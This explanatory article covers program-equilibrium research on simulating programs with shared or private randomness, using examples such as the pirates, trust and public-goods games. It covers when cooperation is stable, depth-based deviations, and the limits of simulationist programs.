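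This does not extend well to large groups. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove that when every player makes independent errors, punishments that fall on everyone together can sustain cooperation only if the expected length of the game is exponentially large in the number of players. The best punishment of this kind is a threshold test like the one above. In a large group, one player's action rarely changes the result of the test compared with how often the group fails by accident, unless the group almost never fails, in which case only an enormous punishment deters anyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that large groups need sanctions aimed at individuals. The repair rule does this in part, since players who kept must contribute while the others do not.

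Large groups also need more information. Without errors, one signal per round reporting whether anybody defected can support cooperation among any number of players. With errors at a fixed rate, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the information needed per round grows in proportion to the group's size, if the chance of the game ending stays the same. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* showed in 2014 that if the signals reveal very little about any one player's action, the players must stay close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round.

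Programs with a shared list satisfy this requirement, because their records contain every player's action in every round. But the result also limits how much they could leave out of those records. Suppose they used the shared numbers to pick m of the n players in each round and recorded only those players' actions. If each player has two actions, each round would then provide at most m bits of information, and the theorem of Sugaya and Wolitzky rules out cooperation when εn/m is large. The average record contains about m/ε actions, so cooperation fails if that number is much smaller than n. Checking fewer players per round would require a smaller ε and more rounds, so the total number of calls would still have to grow roughly in proportion to the number of players.

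## The same programs with private randomness

*Dicey Games* (2026), which studies games whose players can observe only some sources of randomness, calls universal access to shared randomness "rarely realistic". Such access can also weaken privacy or open unintended channels of communication. Public random numbers exist, but Filan pointed out to Oesterheld that there are many sources of them, and it isn't obvious which one a program should use or how to turn it into a stopping rule. In a note added to the transcript, Oesterheld explained that two programs using different public sources are in the same position as programs with no shared numbers. Cooper and colleagues therefore also study the case where every program has only its own random list.

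### One list for each program

The program hardly changes. It receives a single list, independent of everyone else's, and reads its time step T from that list. It then reconstructs the T earlier rounds as before, by removing numbers from the front of the list and running all n programs on the rest. It simulates the other programs on its own list because it cannot access theirs.

The programs still halt, because every simulation that a submitted program starts, at any depth, runs on a shortened copy of the same list, so the programs within that call tree stop together as before. Cooper and colleagues obtain the halting theorem as a special case of the earlier one, and it again allows the players to choose different values of ε. It also holds with one outsider under almost the same conditions. The special symbol that hid privately randomised actions is no longer needed, because any random number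 that a simulated program reads comes from its caller.

Running a single program also takes the same amount of computation as before, but the players can no longer save work by sharing stored results. Each program now needs results for a different list, so ten programs at ε = 0.05 make an average of 1,900 distinct calls in total, however they store the results.

### Records of games that never took place

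Each program still reconstructs a consistent repeated game, in which the simulated players respond to one another round by round, but every program reconstructs a different game. Without shared randomness, Oesterheld said, the history in each program's simulation is "complete fiction". He gave Filan the example of two players who are supposed to punish a third, Alice, if she defects. In the first player's simulation, Alice defects and the other two punish her together, while in the second player's simulation everyone cooperates throughout. In the real game, the first player then punishes Alice, expecting help, and the second cooperates, which is an outcome that occurs in neither simulation.

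The records still show how the other programs behave on typical random numbers, but they no longer show what those programs are about to do. If Alice defects only some of the time, whether a program catches her is independent of whether she defects in the real game and of whether the other program catches her.

A related problem arises when only one of two players can simulate the other. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes an investor, Alice, who can lend money to a robot that acts for Bob. If she lends and the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain 20. If it defects, Bob takes 100 from her. She can also walk away, which leaves both with 0, or pay 2 to simulate the robot before deciding.

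If the simulation reveals the robot's actual choice, there is an equilibrium in which both players profit. Suppose instead that it reveals only the robot's probability of cooperating. Bob can then replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice will still lend to it. The same reasoning takes him down to 5/6, where lending only just breaks even:

20 · 5/6 − 100 · 1/6 = 0.

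Alice can't recover the cost of simulating such a robot, and in the only equilibrium she walks away. Kovařík and colleagues also found games in which this weaker kind of simulation helps. For example, Alice might also be able to make a safer loan that earns both of them less. She would switch to it if the robot cooperated less than about 88% of the time, so Bob has a reason to keep the robot above that level.

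Programs have one advantage over Alice: their authors commit them to a response in advance. She will not walk away over a 1% chance of defection, but a program can punish whenever its record contains a defection. However, it may punish in the wrong game, or be the only program that punishes.

### How a pirate can defect profitably

The three pirates get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 unless both of the others hire the lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. The earlier policy of hiring the lawyer after any deviation can still deter a pirate who always defects, but only if ε is at most about 0.105, roughly half the earlier limit of 1/5. At ε = 0.1, each of the other two programs looks back with probability 0.9, so both hire the lawyer 81% of the time. The defector then averages 9.95, compared with 9.5 under a shared list.

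Defecting only some of the time is more effective, but it has to be done in the right way. If pirate 1's program used a fresh random number in every round to decide whether to defect, a long record would almost certainly contain a defection. Cooper and colleagues give a program that avoids this:

1. Find the stopping point, which is the first number below ε.
2. Read the number immediately after it.
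3. Defect if that number is below q = 3/4, and cooperate otherwise.

A simulation never removes the stopping point or anything after it, so pirate 1's program reads the same deciding number in every round of a record and defects in either all the rounds or none. One record in four has no defections, however many rounds it contains.

Here is one possible game at ε = 0.1:

| Program | Its list | T | Deciding number | Pirate 1's moves in its record | Its action |
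|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, 0.57, … | 3 | 0.57 | Not used | Defects |
| Pirate 2 | 0.48, 0.07, 0.91, … | 1 | 0.91 | Cooperates once | Cooperates |
| Pirate 3 | 0.33, 0.74, 0.02, 0.26, … | 2 | 0.26 | Defects twice | Hires the lawyer |

Pirate 3 can't pay the lawyer alone, so pirate 1 gets 14 and the other two get nothing. If all three had received pirate 1's list, pirates 2 and 3 would both have found three defections and hired the lawyer, and pirate 1 would have got 9.

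To find pirate 1's average payoff, suppose that each of the other two detects the deviation with probability 3/4, the highest possible. A positive ε makes detection rarer and helps pirate 1. The three actions are independent.

If the others respond by hiring the lawyer, both do so with probability (3/4)² = 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. In the remaining 7/16 of games, pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting, with probability 3/4, and 10 by cooperating, with probability 1/4. That is 13 on average. The total is

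9 · 9/16 + 13 · 7/16 = 172/16 = 10¾.

The others could instead respond by defecting. Pirate 1 comes first in the order, so a defection by pirate 1 always brings 14. When pirate 1 cooperates, the payoff is 10 if both of the others also cooperate, which has probability (1/4)², and 0 if either defects. The total is

14 · 3/4 + 10 · 1/4 · (1/4)² = 10½ + 5/32 = 10 21/32.

Both figures are above 10, so pirate 1 gains under either response. Combining the two responses doesn't remove the gain. If one pirate hires the lawyer and the other defects, the lawyer goes unpaid and pirate 1 fares as if both had defected. Cooper and colleagues show that every mixture gives pirate 1 at least as much as the worse of the two pure responses. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for these programs, whatever their policies and however small their ε.

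The payoffs depend on the choice of 3/4. For a general q, they are 10 + 4q − q² − 4q³ if the others hire the lawyer and 14q + 10(1 − q)³ if the others defect.

| q | Others hire the lawyer | Others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 0.9 | 9.87 | 12.61 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

The lawyer is almost useless against rare defection, because at q = 0.1 both of the others hire the lawyer in only 1% of games. Defecting in response works well against rare defection, because it takes 10 from pirate 1 in games where pirate 1 happens to cooperate, but it fails against a pirate who defects often and so has little to lose. Neither response deters pirate 1 when q is between about 0.69 and 0.88, even if the others know q in advance.

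The damage to the others can be much larger than pirate 1's gain. Against programs that hire the lawyer, pirate 1's best choice is q = 1/2. With ε close to zero, pirate 1 then averages 11.25 and the other two get about 5.9 each. When pirate 1 defects, the other two lose everything unless both hire the lawyer.

### Which outcomes remain stable

Cooper and colleagues extend this argument to a test for any game. In the target outcome, each player i uses a strategy s_i and receives v_i on average. Before the game, the other players each choose a response to every action that i might be observed taking instead. Player i then picks a deviation and a probability q of using it. Each of the others responds to that deviation with probability q, independently of i's real action and of one another. The target can be stable only if, for every player i, the others have responses that leave i with no profitable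 deviation at any q.

In symbols, let s′_i be the strategy that player i switches to, and let S′_j(a) be player j's response to observing action a. Write S′_j(s′_i) for the average response when player i's deviation is itself random. The condition is

v_i ≥ min over S′ of [max over q and s′_i of u_i],

where player i plays (1 − q)s_i + q s′_i and every other player j independently plays (1 − q)s_j + q S′_j(s′_i).

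The condition is necessary because any player can use pirate 1's trick of reading the number after the stopping point. It is also almost sufficient, because no deviation is harder to catch than this trick. When a program looks back at all, the last round of its record is a run of the deviator's program on fresh random numbers. If that program deviates with probability q in the real game, it deviates with probability q in that round too. The deviation therefore shows up in a record with probability at least (1 − ε)q, which approaches q as ε shrinks. Pirate 1's trick keeps the probability at this minimum by making all earlier rounds agree with the last one.

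To prove that a target is stable, Cooper and colleagues need every deviation to cost the deviator something, in proportion to q. For some λ > 0, the condition becomes

v_i ≥ min over S′ of [max over q and s′_i of (u_i + λq)].

The extra term leaves room for the small errors that come from a positive ε. (Their paper prints −λq in the statement of this result, but the proof needs +λq. With the minus sign, a large enough λ would make the condition true for any feasible payoffs, including the pirates' 10 each.)

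The players must also be able to produce the target by randomising independently. With a shared list, two players could take turns using a narrow road, one in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. With private lists, each program draws its own round number. When ε is small, one program draws an odd number and the other an even number in about half of games, so both use the road in about a quarter of games and neither does in another quarter.

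Checking every q can be laborious, but there is a simpler test for very small ones. If each player departs from the target with a tiny probability q, the chance that two particular players depart in the same game is about q², which is negligible. Only the effects of one player departing alone matter. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a target is out of reach if some player i has a deviation s′_i for which

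Σ_j [u_i(s′_j, s_−j) − v_i] > 0,

whatever responses s′_j the other players choose. The sum runs over all the players, including i, and u_i(s′_j, s_−j) is player i's payoff when only player j departs from the target.

The pirates pass this test even though their cooperation is unstable. Pirate 1 gains 4 by defecting alone and loses 10 if only pirate 2 or only pirate 3 defects, so the sum can be as low as 4 − 10 − 10 = −16. The test can therefore rule out a target but cannot confirm that it is stable. If pirates 2 and 3 could only cooperate or hire the lawyer, the test would rule out full cooperation. Either of them hiring the lawyer alone does not change pirate 1's payoff, so the sum would be 4 + 0 + 0 = 4.

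### Mixed play in a trust game

Private lists still allow more than Oesterheld's original two-player program, which observes a single action. Cooper and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which player 1 can keep 3, leaving player 2 with 0, or send the money to player 2. Sending the money doubles it to 6. Player 2 then either returns 4 and keeps 2, or greedily returns 2 and keeps 4. The players want to split the gains about equally, so player 1 always sends and player 2 is greedy about half the time.

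The original program can't hold player 2 to that, because when it observes a greedy action, it can't determine whether the action belongs to the agreed half. A program with a longer record can follow a schedule in which player 2's program is generous in odd rounds and greedy in even ones. Player 1's program then keeps the money if the last round in its record was odd and player 2 was greedy in it. At ε = 0.1, the players average 3.05 and 2.95. If player 2 were always greedy, player 1 would keep the money 47% of the time, and player 2's average would fall to about 2.1.

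### Games in which punishers need not act together

The pirates fail because hiring the lawyer works only if two of them do it in the same game. In many games each punishment does its own separate damage. Cooper and colleagues call a game additively separable if every player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action:

u_i(a₁, …, a_n) = u_i1(a₁) + … + u_in(a_n).

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if the terms are correlated, so average payoffs in such a game depend only on how often each player takes each action. Private lists don't change those frequencies. A program's output depends on its own list and the others' code, so it has the same distribution whether or not the others received the same list. Every player's average payoff is therefore the same as with shared randomness.

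The folk theorem therefore holds again for additively separable games. For a small enough common ε, these programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce by randomising independently, provided everyone gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. Ruling out correlated plans excludes no payoffs here, because independent plans with the same action frequencies for each player give the same average payoffs.

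The linear public goods game is of this kind. Player i's payoff is

u_i = [1 − c_i + (r/n)c_i] + the sum of (r/n)c_j over all other players j.

The bracket depends only on player i's action, and each remaining term depends only on one other player's action. Suppose that player i keeps with probability q, using pirate 1's trick, and that the others stop contributing after any defection in their records. Player i gains (1 − r/n)q. Each of the n − 1 others responds with probability (1 − ε)q, which costs player i r/n each time. The deviation does not pay if

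1 − r/n ≤ (n − 1)(1 − ε)(r/n),

which gives the same limit on ε as a shared list. The players don't even need the same ε in this game. Since the responses simply add up, it is enough that the average ε among the others is within the limit.

Accidental errors also have the same average effect, though they are distributed differently. If ten programs never forgive, ε = 0.05 and 1% of results are wrong, each program contributes about 35% of the time with either kind of list. With a shared list and matching records, all ten contribute in about 32% of games. With private lists, this happens about once in 35,000 games, because each program would need a clean record of its own. The average payoff at r = 3 is 1.70 in both cases.

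Such differences would matter if the group needed a minimum number of contributors. For example, three farmers might maintain a flood wall. Each can do their share of the work, which lowers their payoff by 1, or shirk. The wall holds if at most one of them shirks. Otherwise it floods, which lowers every farmer's payoff by 10. A single shirker does no damage but a second causes a flood, so the payoffs can't be written as a sum of separate terms.

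With a shared list, the programs can easily sustain full maintenance, because if one farmer shirks, both of the others shirk in response. With private lists, full maintenance fails the simple test for small deviations: shirking alone saves 1, and neither of the others can do any damage alone, so the sum is 1. Suppose that one farmer shirks in 2% of games and the others each respond in 2% of games, independently. Two or more then shirk in only about 0.12% of games, so the farmer loses 0.012 per game on average and saves 0.02, a net gain of about 0.008. Even the best choice of q, about 1.7%, gains the farmer less than 0.01 per game, whereas pirate 1 can gain more than 0.6.

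### Punishing the first defector

Additive separability also solves the game that defeated programs with a single call, in which player 1 can punish only by moving 3 from player 2 to player 3 or the reverse. Cooper and colleagues use these policies:

- Player 1 cooperates if nobody has defected, and otherwise punishes whoever defected first.
- Players 2 and 3 cooperate if nobody has defected, and otherwise defect.

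Filan wondered whether private lists would bring back the earlier confusion. If player 1's program observes player 3 defecting, player 3 might be responding to a defection by player 2 that appears only in player 3's own record. Oesterheld replied that this isn't a problem, because player 1's program runs player 3's program on player 1's numbers. Any defection the simulated player 3 responds to is therefore also in player 1's record, one round earlier, so the order of events is clear within each record even though the record may be fictional.

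Now suppose that player 2 defects with overall probability q. This brings an extra 5 each time. Players 1 and 3 each catch it with probability at least (1 − ε)q, and each response takes 3 from player 2. The net change is at most

5q − (3 + 3)(1 − ε)q = q(6ε − 1),

which is negative for ε below 1/6. The same calculation applies to player 3, and player 1 has nothing to gain by deviating. The three programs are therefore in equilibrium, with 6 for each player.

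Comparing this game with the pirates' game shows how much the results depend on the form of the punishment. The table gives the results at ε = 0.1 when one player always defects (pirate 1 in the pirates' game, player 2 in this one).

| | Shared list | Private lists |
|---|---|---|
| Both others respond | 90% | 81% |
| Only one responds | 0% | 18% |
| Neither responds | 10% | 1% |
| Player 2's average payoff (6 for cooperating) | 5.6 | 5.6 |
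| Pirate 1's average payoff (10 for cooperating) | 9.5 | 9.95 |

With private lists, the two punishers act together less often, but they also both miss the defection less often. Player 2's expected loss stays exactly the same, because one response takes 3 and two take 6. Pirate 1's expected loss falls, because a single response takes nothing from it.

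## What no simulating program can reach without shared randomness

Pirate 1 profited from defecting by exploiting the design of the other two programs, which each reconstructed a single record of past rounds and stopped with the same probability at every round. Pirate 2's program could instead run pirate 1's a thousand times on fresh random numbers, or always look back at least five rounds. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask what programs with private randomness can achieve if they may run the others in any way they like. They can achieve some new outcomes, but not the pirates' cooperation.

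### Programs that only run other programs

The question requires a definition of a simulating program, because an unrestricted program could compare texts, which already sustains the pirates' cooperation. Cooper and colleagues call a program simulationist if it uses the submitted programs only by running them. It may run any of them, including its own code, on any list of random numbers. It must also give the program it runs a list of opponents, each of which must be either a submitted program or another simulationist program.

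The definition is recursive. It starts from programs that plainly qualify, such as one that always defects, and builds up from there. Without the restriction on opponents, a program could learn about its opponent's text indirectly. Suppose in the prisoner's dilemma, player 1's program runs player 2's program against a spy, a small program that gives if its opponent's file contains an even number of spaces and keeps otherwise. If player 2 submitted a FairBot, it will usually run the spy and copy its action. Player 1's program can then infer something about the spacing in player 2's file without inspecting it. Oesterheld told Filan that this would "smuggle this non-behaviorism back in". The recursive definition excludes the spy because the spy inspects text.

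With three players, the leak can also expose the code of a player whose program simulates no others. Player 1's program could run player 2's program against a spy program and player 3's program. If player 2's program then runs the spy on player 3's code and a stored file, the spy can compare the two texts and output whether they match. Player 1's action would then depend on the exact text of player 3's code.

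### Looking twice in a trust game

Simulationist programs can do better than the ε-grounded ones in the following trust game. Player 1 receives 3 and either keeps it or sends it to player 2, in which case it doubles to 6. Player 2 is then either fair and returns 4, or greedy and returns nothing.

| | Player 2 is fair | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 sends** | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

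The players would like player 1 to send and player 2 to be fair, but the ε-grounded programs can't sustain this with private lists. Player 2 gains 4 by being greedy while player 1 still sends, and loses only 2 if player 1 keeps the money while player 2 is still fair. The sum of these changes is 4 − 2 = 2, which is positive, so the outcome fails the test for small deviations.

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem with two different programs. Player 2 submits one that is always fair and never simulates anyone. Player 1's program splits its random list into the odd and even entries, runs player 2's program once on each half, and sends the money only if both runs are fair.

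Suppose player 2 switches to a program that is greedy with probability q. The two simulations and the real run use independent random numbers, so player 1 sends with probability (1 − q)², and player 2 averages

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q).

This falls steadily as q rises from zero. With only one simulation, the average would be (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which rises at first.

| How often player 2 is greedy | Player 2's payoff, one simulation | Player 2's payoff, two simulations |
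|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 2.16 | 1.94 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 therefore has no reason to be greedy, and player 1 already gets the highest payoff in the game, so the two programs are in equilibrium.

The difference here comes from the second sample, which player 1 can take safely because player 2's program makes no calls. Oesterheld told Filan that if only one player needs to simulate, that player's program can even run the other's 10,000 times. When both programs simulate, repeated sampling again creates a tree of calls that may never end. Cooper and colleagues point out that a program can still take several samples if it ensures that every simulated program is at an earlier time step than itself.

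The players also look to different depths. Player 1's program always looks one step back, and player 2's never looks. But the ε-grounded programs all choose their time steps in the same way, whether or not a player has anyone to watch. Depths can differ in other ways too, and programs don't have to set them by stopping with a fixed probability at each step.

But more samples bring more false alarms. If one simulation in a hundred wrongly shows greed, player 1's program keeps the money about 2% of the time with two samples and 63% with a hundred. Two samples are just enough to deter greed in this game, so more would only add errors.

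### Why programs may not punish by hanging

Cooper and colleagues define equilibrium by comparing only programs that halt against each other. A program could exploit this definition by running forever whenever it detects a deviation, so they have to close this loophole before looking for the limits of simulationist programs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, player 2 might submit a program that always gives. Player 1's program simulates player 2's program, keeps if that program gives, and otherwise loops forever. Player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 0. Player 2 would like to keep, but any program that sometimes keeps sometimes leaves player 1's program running forever, so the definition does not count it as an alternative. The pair is formally an equilibrium, even though player 2 could guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by keeping in the ordinary game.

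Cooper and colleagues therefore require programs to halt "output independently", meaning that they halt with probability 1 and still do so if one player substitutes any program that halts on every input where the original did. Player 1's looping program fails this test because substituting a program that always keeps causes the loop, even though the substitute halts on every input. Under the requirement, any player can switch to a program that secures the minimax payoff, so no equilibrium gives a player less than that.

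The ε-grounded programs meet the requirement because their random numbers determine which calls they make, regardless of the actions those calls return. A substitute program can cut some branches of the call tree short, but it cannot make the others grow.

### A deviation that only deeper programs can find

In the earlier trick, Pirate 1 read the number just after the stopping point, so that every round in a record showed the same behaviour. A program that took many independent samples would probably detect this. To prove a limit for all simulationist programs, Cooper and colleagues need a deviation that no amount of sampling can reveal.

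They hide it according to depth. A program's depth is the number of levels in its call tree, which is 0 if it makes no calls. For the ε-grounded programs, depth equals the time step T. Every simulationist program has a depth. It depends on the program's random list and is finite with probability 1 because the program halts.

Player i can now replace the original program with one that works as follows.

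1. Run the original program on the list received, and measure its depth.
2. If the depth is below some number t, output the original program's action.
3. Otherwise, deviate.

If the new program receives any opponents other than the ones actually submitted, it behaves exactly like the original.

Suppose that the deviation starts at depth 5, and that player j's program also happens to have depth 5. Every program that it runs, directly or indirectly, has depth 4 or less. At those depths player i's new program does exactly what the old one did, so every simulation returns the same result as before. A thousand simulations would all return the same results too. Player j's program can detect the deviation only if its own depth is at least 6. (A program that read text could notice the replacement at once, which is why the proof needs simulationist programs.)

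Write T_i for player i's depth. Player i deviates with probability P(T_i ≥ t), and each other player j can respond with probability at most P(T_j ≥ t + 1). The depths are independent because each program has its own list. If a set of payoffs is an equilibrium, there must be some choice of depth distributions for which this kind of deviation never pays, whatever the value of t and whatever player i does instead. In symbols, when each player's agreed strategy c is the same at all depths, every player i must have

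v_i ≥ max over t and d_i of [min over s of u_i],

where player i plays d_i with probability P(T_i ≥ t) and c_i otherwise, and each other player j independently plays the punishment s_j with probability P(T_j ≥ t + 1) and c_j otherwise. If the agreed strategies vary with depth, the general version uses each player's strategy at each depth in place of c.

This test assumes that the punishers can choose the best punishment for each deviation and know exactly how likely the deviator is to take each action at every lower depth, whereas a real program has only samples. Therefore, no set of simulationist programs that halt and produce their outputs independently can attain an outcome that fails the test, but passing the test doesn't guarantee that an outcome is attainable.

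### The pirates again

Suppose some simulationist programs sustained full cooperation, which pays each pirate 10. Suppose also that pirate 1 defects at depth t or more, which happens with probability p. As before, defecting pays 14, or 9 if both others hire the lawyer.

If p is at least 3/4, the others can't deter pirate 1 by defecting in response. Even if they always defected, pirate 1 would still get 14 at least three-quarters of the time, for an average of at least 10.5. Mixing the two responses doesn't help either, so they have to hire the lawyer.

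Let b be the probability that pirate 2's program is deep enough to respond, and suppose, as favourably as possible, that pirate 3 always responds. When pirate 2 responds as well, pirate 1 gets 9, a loss of 1. When pirate 2 does not, pirate 1 gains 4 by defecting, with probability p. Deterrence therefore requires

4p(1 − b) − b ≤ 0, or equivalently b ≥ 4p/(4p + 1).

The right-hand side increases with p and equals 3/4 at p = 3/4. So if pirate 1 reaches depth t with probability at least 3/4, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4.

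Cooper and colleagues apply this twice. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 2's program must then reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could defect, starting at depth t + 1, and the payoffs are the same as for pirate 1, since pirate 2 is always among the first two defectors. To deter pirate 2, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

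Starting from depth 0 shows what the programs would have to do to avoid the contradiction:

| Deviation | Probability, at least | What deterrence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 defects at any depth | 1 | Pirate 2 reaches depth 1 with probability 0.8 |
| Pirate 2 defects at depth 1 or more | 0.8 | Pirate 1 reaches depth 2 with probability 0.762 |
| Pirate 1 defects at depth 2 or more | 0.762 | Pirate 2 reaches depth 3 with probability 0.753 |
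| Pirate 2 defects at depth 3 or more | 0.753 | Pirate 1 reaches depth 4 with probability 0.751 |

The required probability keeps falling but never drops below 3/4. Each program would have to reach any given depth with probability at least 3/4, so it would run forever with probability at least 3/4.

Therefore, no simulationist programs that halt output-independently can sustain the pirates' cooperation with private randomness. Programs that compare texts can get each pirate 10, so Tennenholtz's folk theorem does not carry over to simulationist programs. The pirates can still get 9 each if all three hire the lawyer without looking at one another, because no pirate can then change the outcome alone.

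With a shared list and a common ε, this difficulty doesn't arise, because all three programs have the same depth.

### A government and 99 citizens

The depth test would be much easier to apply if we could assume that every program stops with a constant probability at each level, as the ε-grounded programs do. But Cooper and colleagues construct a game in which this assumption would rule out an outcome that passes the general test.

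The players are a government and 99 citizens. The government chooses democracy or dictatorship, and each citizen pays or evades taxes. The government's payoff depends on how many citizens evade:

| | Nobody evades | 1 to 98 evade | All 99 evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| **Dictatorship** | 1 | 1 | −100 |

A citizen's payoff depends only on the government's action and the citizen's own:

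| | Pays | Evades |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | 0 | 1 |
| **Dictatorship** | −0.1 | −10 |

The target outcome is a democracy in which everyone pays. The government would gain 1 by deviating to a dictatorship, and a citizen would gain 1 by evading.

Consider a citizen who evades only at great depths, with a small probability p, and a government that responds with dictatorship with probability q. The citizen's average payoff changes by

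p − 0.1q − 10.9pq.

When p and q are both tiny, the last term hardly matters, because the citizen is almost always paying when the government becomes a dictatorship, and the loss is then only 0.1. So to deter rare evasion, q must be about ten times p. For every large t, the government's program must reach depth t + 1 about ten times as often as the citizen's reaches depth t.

For example, if every program stops with probability 0.01 at each level, a citizen can gain by evading only at depth 500 or more. The citizen evades in 0.66% of games and the government responds in 0.65%, which leaves the citizen about 0.005 better off on average.

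If stopping probabilities are constant, the government's program can stay far enough ahead at great depths only if its stopping probability is lower than every citizen's. It is then more likely than any citizen's program to reach each depth from 1 upwards. Let t be the greatest depth that the government's program reaches with probability at least 0.93, and suppose the government becomes a dictatorship from depth t on. Each citizen's program reaches depth t + 1 with probability below 0.93. The chance that all 99 do so, and can overthrow the government by evading together, is less than 0.93⁹⁹, or about 0.0008. The government gains 1 at least 93% of the time. It can lose 10 in the remaining 7% or less, when it is still a democracy but some citizens evade, and the risk of overthrow lowers its expected payoff by less than 0.08. Its expected gain is therefore at least 0.15, so no constant stopping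 probabilities work.

Other distributions of depth pass the test. Cooper and colleagues give the government's program depth 0 in 80% of games. In the rest it reaches at least depth 1, and from there it stops with probability 0.01 at each level. A citizen's program has depth exactly 1 in 99% of games. In the remaining 1% it reaches at least depth 2, and then also stops with probability 0.01 at each level. The table gives the average gain from four deviations:

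| Deviation | Probability of deviating | Probability that each punisher responds | Deviator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, at any depth | 1 | 1 | −100 |
| Government, at depth 1 or more | 0.2 | 0.01 | −4.8 |
| A citizen, at depth 1 or more | 1 | 0.198 | −1.2 |
| A citizen, at depth 2 or more | 0.01 | 0.196 | −0.03 |

Every citizen's program looks at least one level down, so all 99 detect a government that is always a dictatorship. If the government deviates only at depth 1 or more, each citizen has just a 1% chance of responding, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 99 does. This usually happens while the government is still a democracy, which costs it 10. At greater depths the government's program is about twenty times as likely as a citizen's to be deep enough, and this deters rare evasion. Deviations that start deeper still also fail to pay. (The published calculation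 uses a loss of 100, not 10, for citizens who evade under a dictatorship, but the conclusions hold with either figure.)

Cooper and colleagues don't construct programs that sustain the democracy. They show only that the depth test does not exclude it.

### What is known about two players

The argument against the pirates needs a punishment that two players have to carry out together, so it leaves open whether two-player games face a similar limit. Cooper and colleagues prove that a large class of two-player outcomes passes the depth test. Let c₁ and c₂ be the agreed strategies, with payoffs v₁ and v₂. The theorem has three conditions:

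- Both players get strictly more than their minimax payoff.
- Every other pair of strategies makes at least one player worse off.
- For every other pair of strategies s₁ and s₂, at least one player i has [u_i(s₁, c₂) − v_i] + [u_i(c₁, s₂) − v_i] < 0.

The last condition requires the sum from the earlier test for small deviations to be negative for at least one player.

The proof follows the same chain of requirements as the pirates' table. If player 1 deviates with probability p, player 2 must respond with some minimum probability, and that minimum determines how often player 1's program must be deep enough to deter player 2. In the prisoner's dilemma where a player keeps 1 or gives 3, each response takes 3 from a player who gained 1, so the requirements are 1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on, each a third of the one before. The probabilities can fall to zero, as they must for the programs to halt.

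A single step may raise the requirement. In the trust game, if player 2 is greedy 10% of the time, player 1 must respond about 17% of the time. The chain then ends, because player 1 has no temptation for player 2 to deter. When both players have temptations, the three conditions ensure that one step in each direction lowers the requirement overall. With the pirates, the requirement gets stuck at 3/4. In the proof, player 1's program can stop with a small constant probability at each level, but player 2's depth distribution must be fitted to the game.

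No one yet knows whether simulationist programs can always attain these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues sketch a design that might. Each player's program draws its time step from a distribution chosen for that player. It then runs the other programs at earlier steps, setting each one's step by supplying a suitable first random number. It takes k independent samples of each program's action for steps before some cutoff, and only one for later steps. Every call goes to an earlier step, so the programs halt however many samples they take.

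The repeated samples show more accurately what a program does at early steps. A deviation that starts only at a late step is rare, and the hope is that the players can deter it with whatever response hurts the deviator most while everyone else follows the agreement. The program also checks each simulated action against what the agreed program would have done with the same information, so it can distinguish a player who deviates from one who is punishing someone else.

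The samples would require many calls. If a program runs two players' programs ten times each at every earlier step, it makes 20 calls at step 1, 440 at step 2 and 9,260 at step 3, not counting the calls needed for checking. Storing results would save less than it did with a shared list, because different samples use different random numbers.

Cooper and colleagues conjecture that such programs can attain the equilibria of a corresponding game in which each player learns their own time step and sees the same samples of the others' behaviour at earlier steps, along with what each sampled player had observed. The printed conjecture describes this game but omits the conclusion, which is inferred here from the surrounding discussion. Even a proof would leave a gap of unknown size, because the depth test assumes that players know one another's exact probabilities at earlier steps, while players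 in this game see only samples.

In February 2026, Oesterheld told Filan that there was still no full characterisation for simulationist programs in general. Speaking from memory, he thought the two-player question was open too. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues described simulation and proof as closely related, since a completed run proves what a program does. But they concentrate on two-player programs that search for proofs, because naive mutual simulation can go on forever. They also assume that all the permitted programs halt against one another. Their results therefore settle neither the conjecture nor the two-player question.

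## Where coordinated stopping could come from

The pirates can cooperate if their programs share a random list, but not if each simulating program has only its own. Players could get shared randomness from public random numbers, if everyone read the same ones in the same way. Researchers have proposed three other sources: a device that tracks how deep each call is, a simulator that runs the whole game for everyone, and random bits that the players include in their programs.

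### A device that tracks the depth of each call

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses a randomisation device that can read the call stack, a computer's record of which program has called which. A submitted program is at level 1, the programs it calls are at level 2, and so on. The device draws one random number for each level and gives it to every call at that level. Leaving aside private information, which DiGiovanni and Clifton's full version handles, Cooper and colleagues describe the program roughly as follows.

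1. If the number for this level is below ε, play the agreed strategy without looking at anyone.
2. Otherwise run the programs of all the other players.
3. If they all play their part of the agreement, play the agreed strategy too. If one of them does not, hold that player to the minimax payoff.

This is close to the scheme in which every program simulates all the others. With three players and ε = 0.1, a program in that scheme halts with probability 1/9, because each call decides separately whether to stop. With the device, all the calls at a level stop or continue together. If the numbers for the first three levels are 0.62, 0.35 and 0.04, each submitted program makes two calls, those calls make four more, and all four stop.

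The device gives a program its level's number but not the level itself, so a program still can't tell whether it is being simulated.

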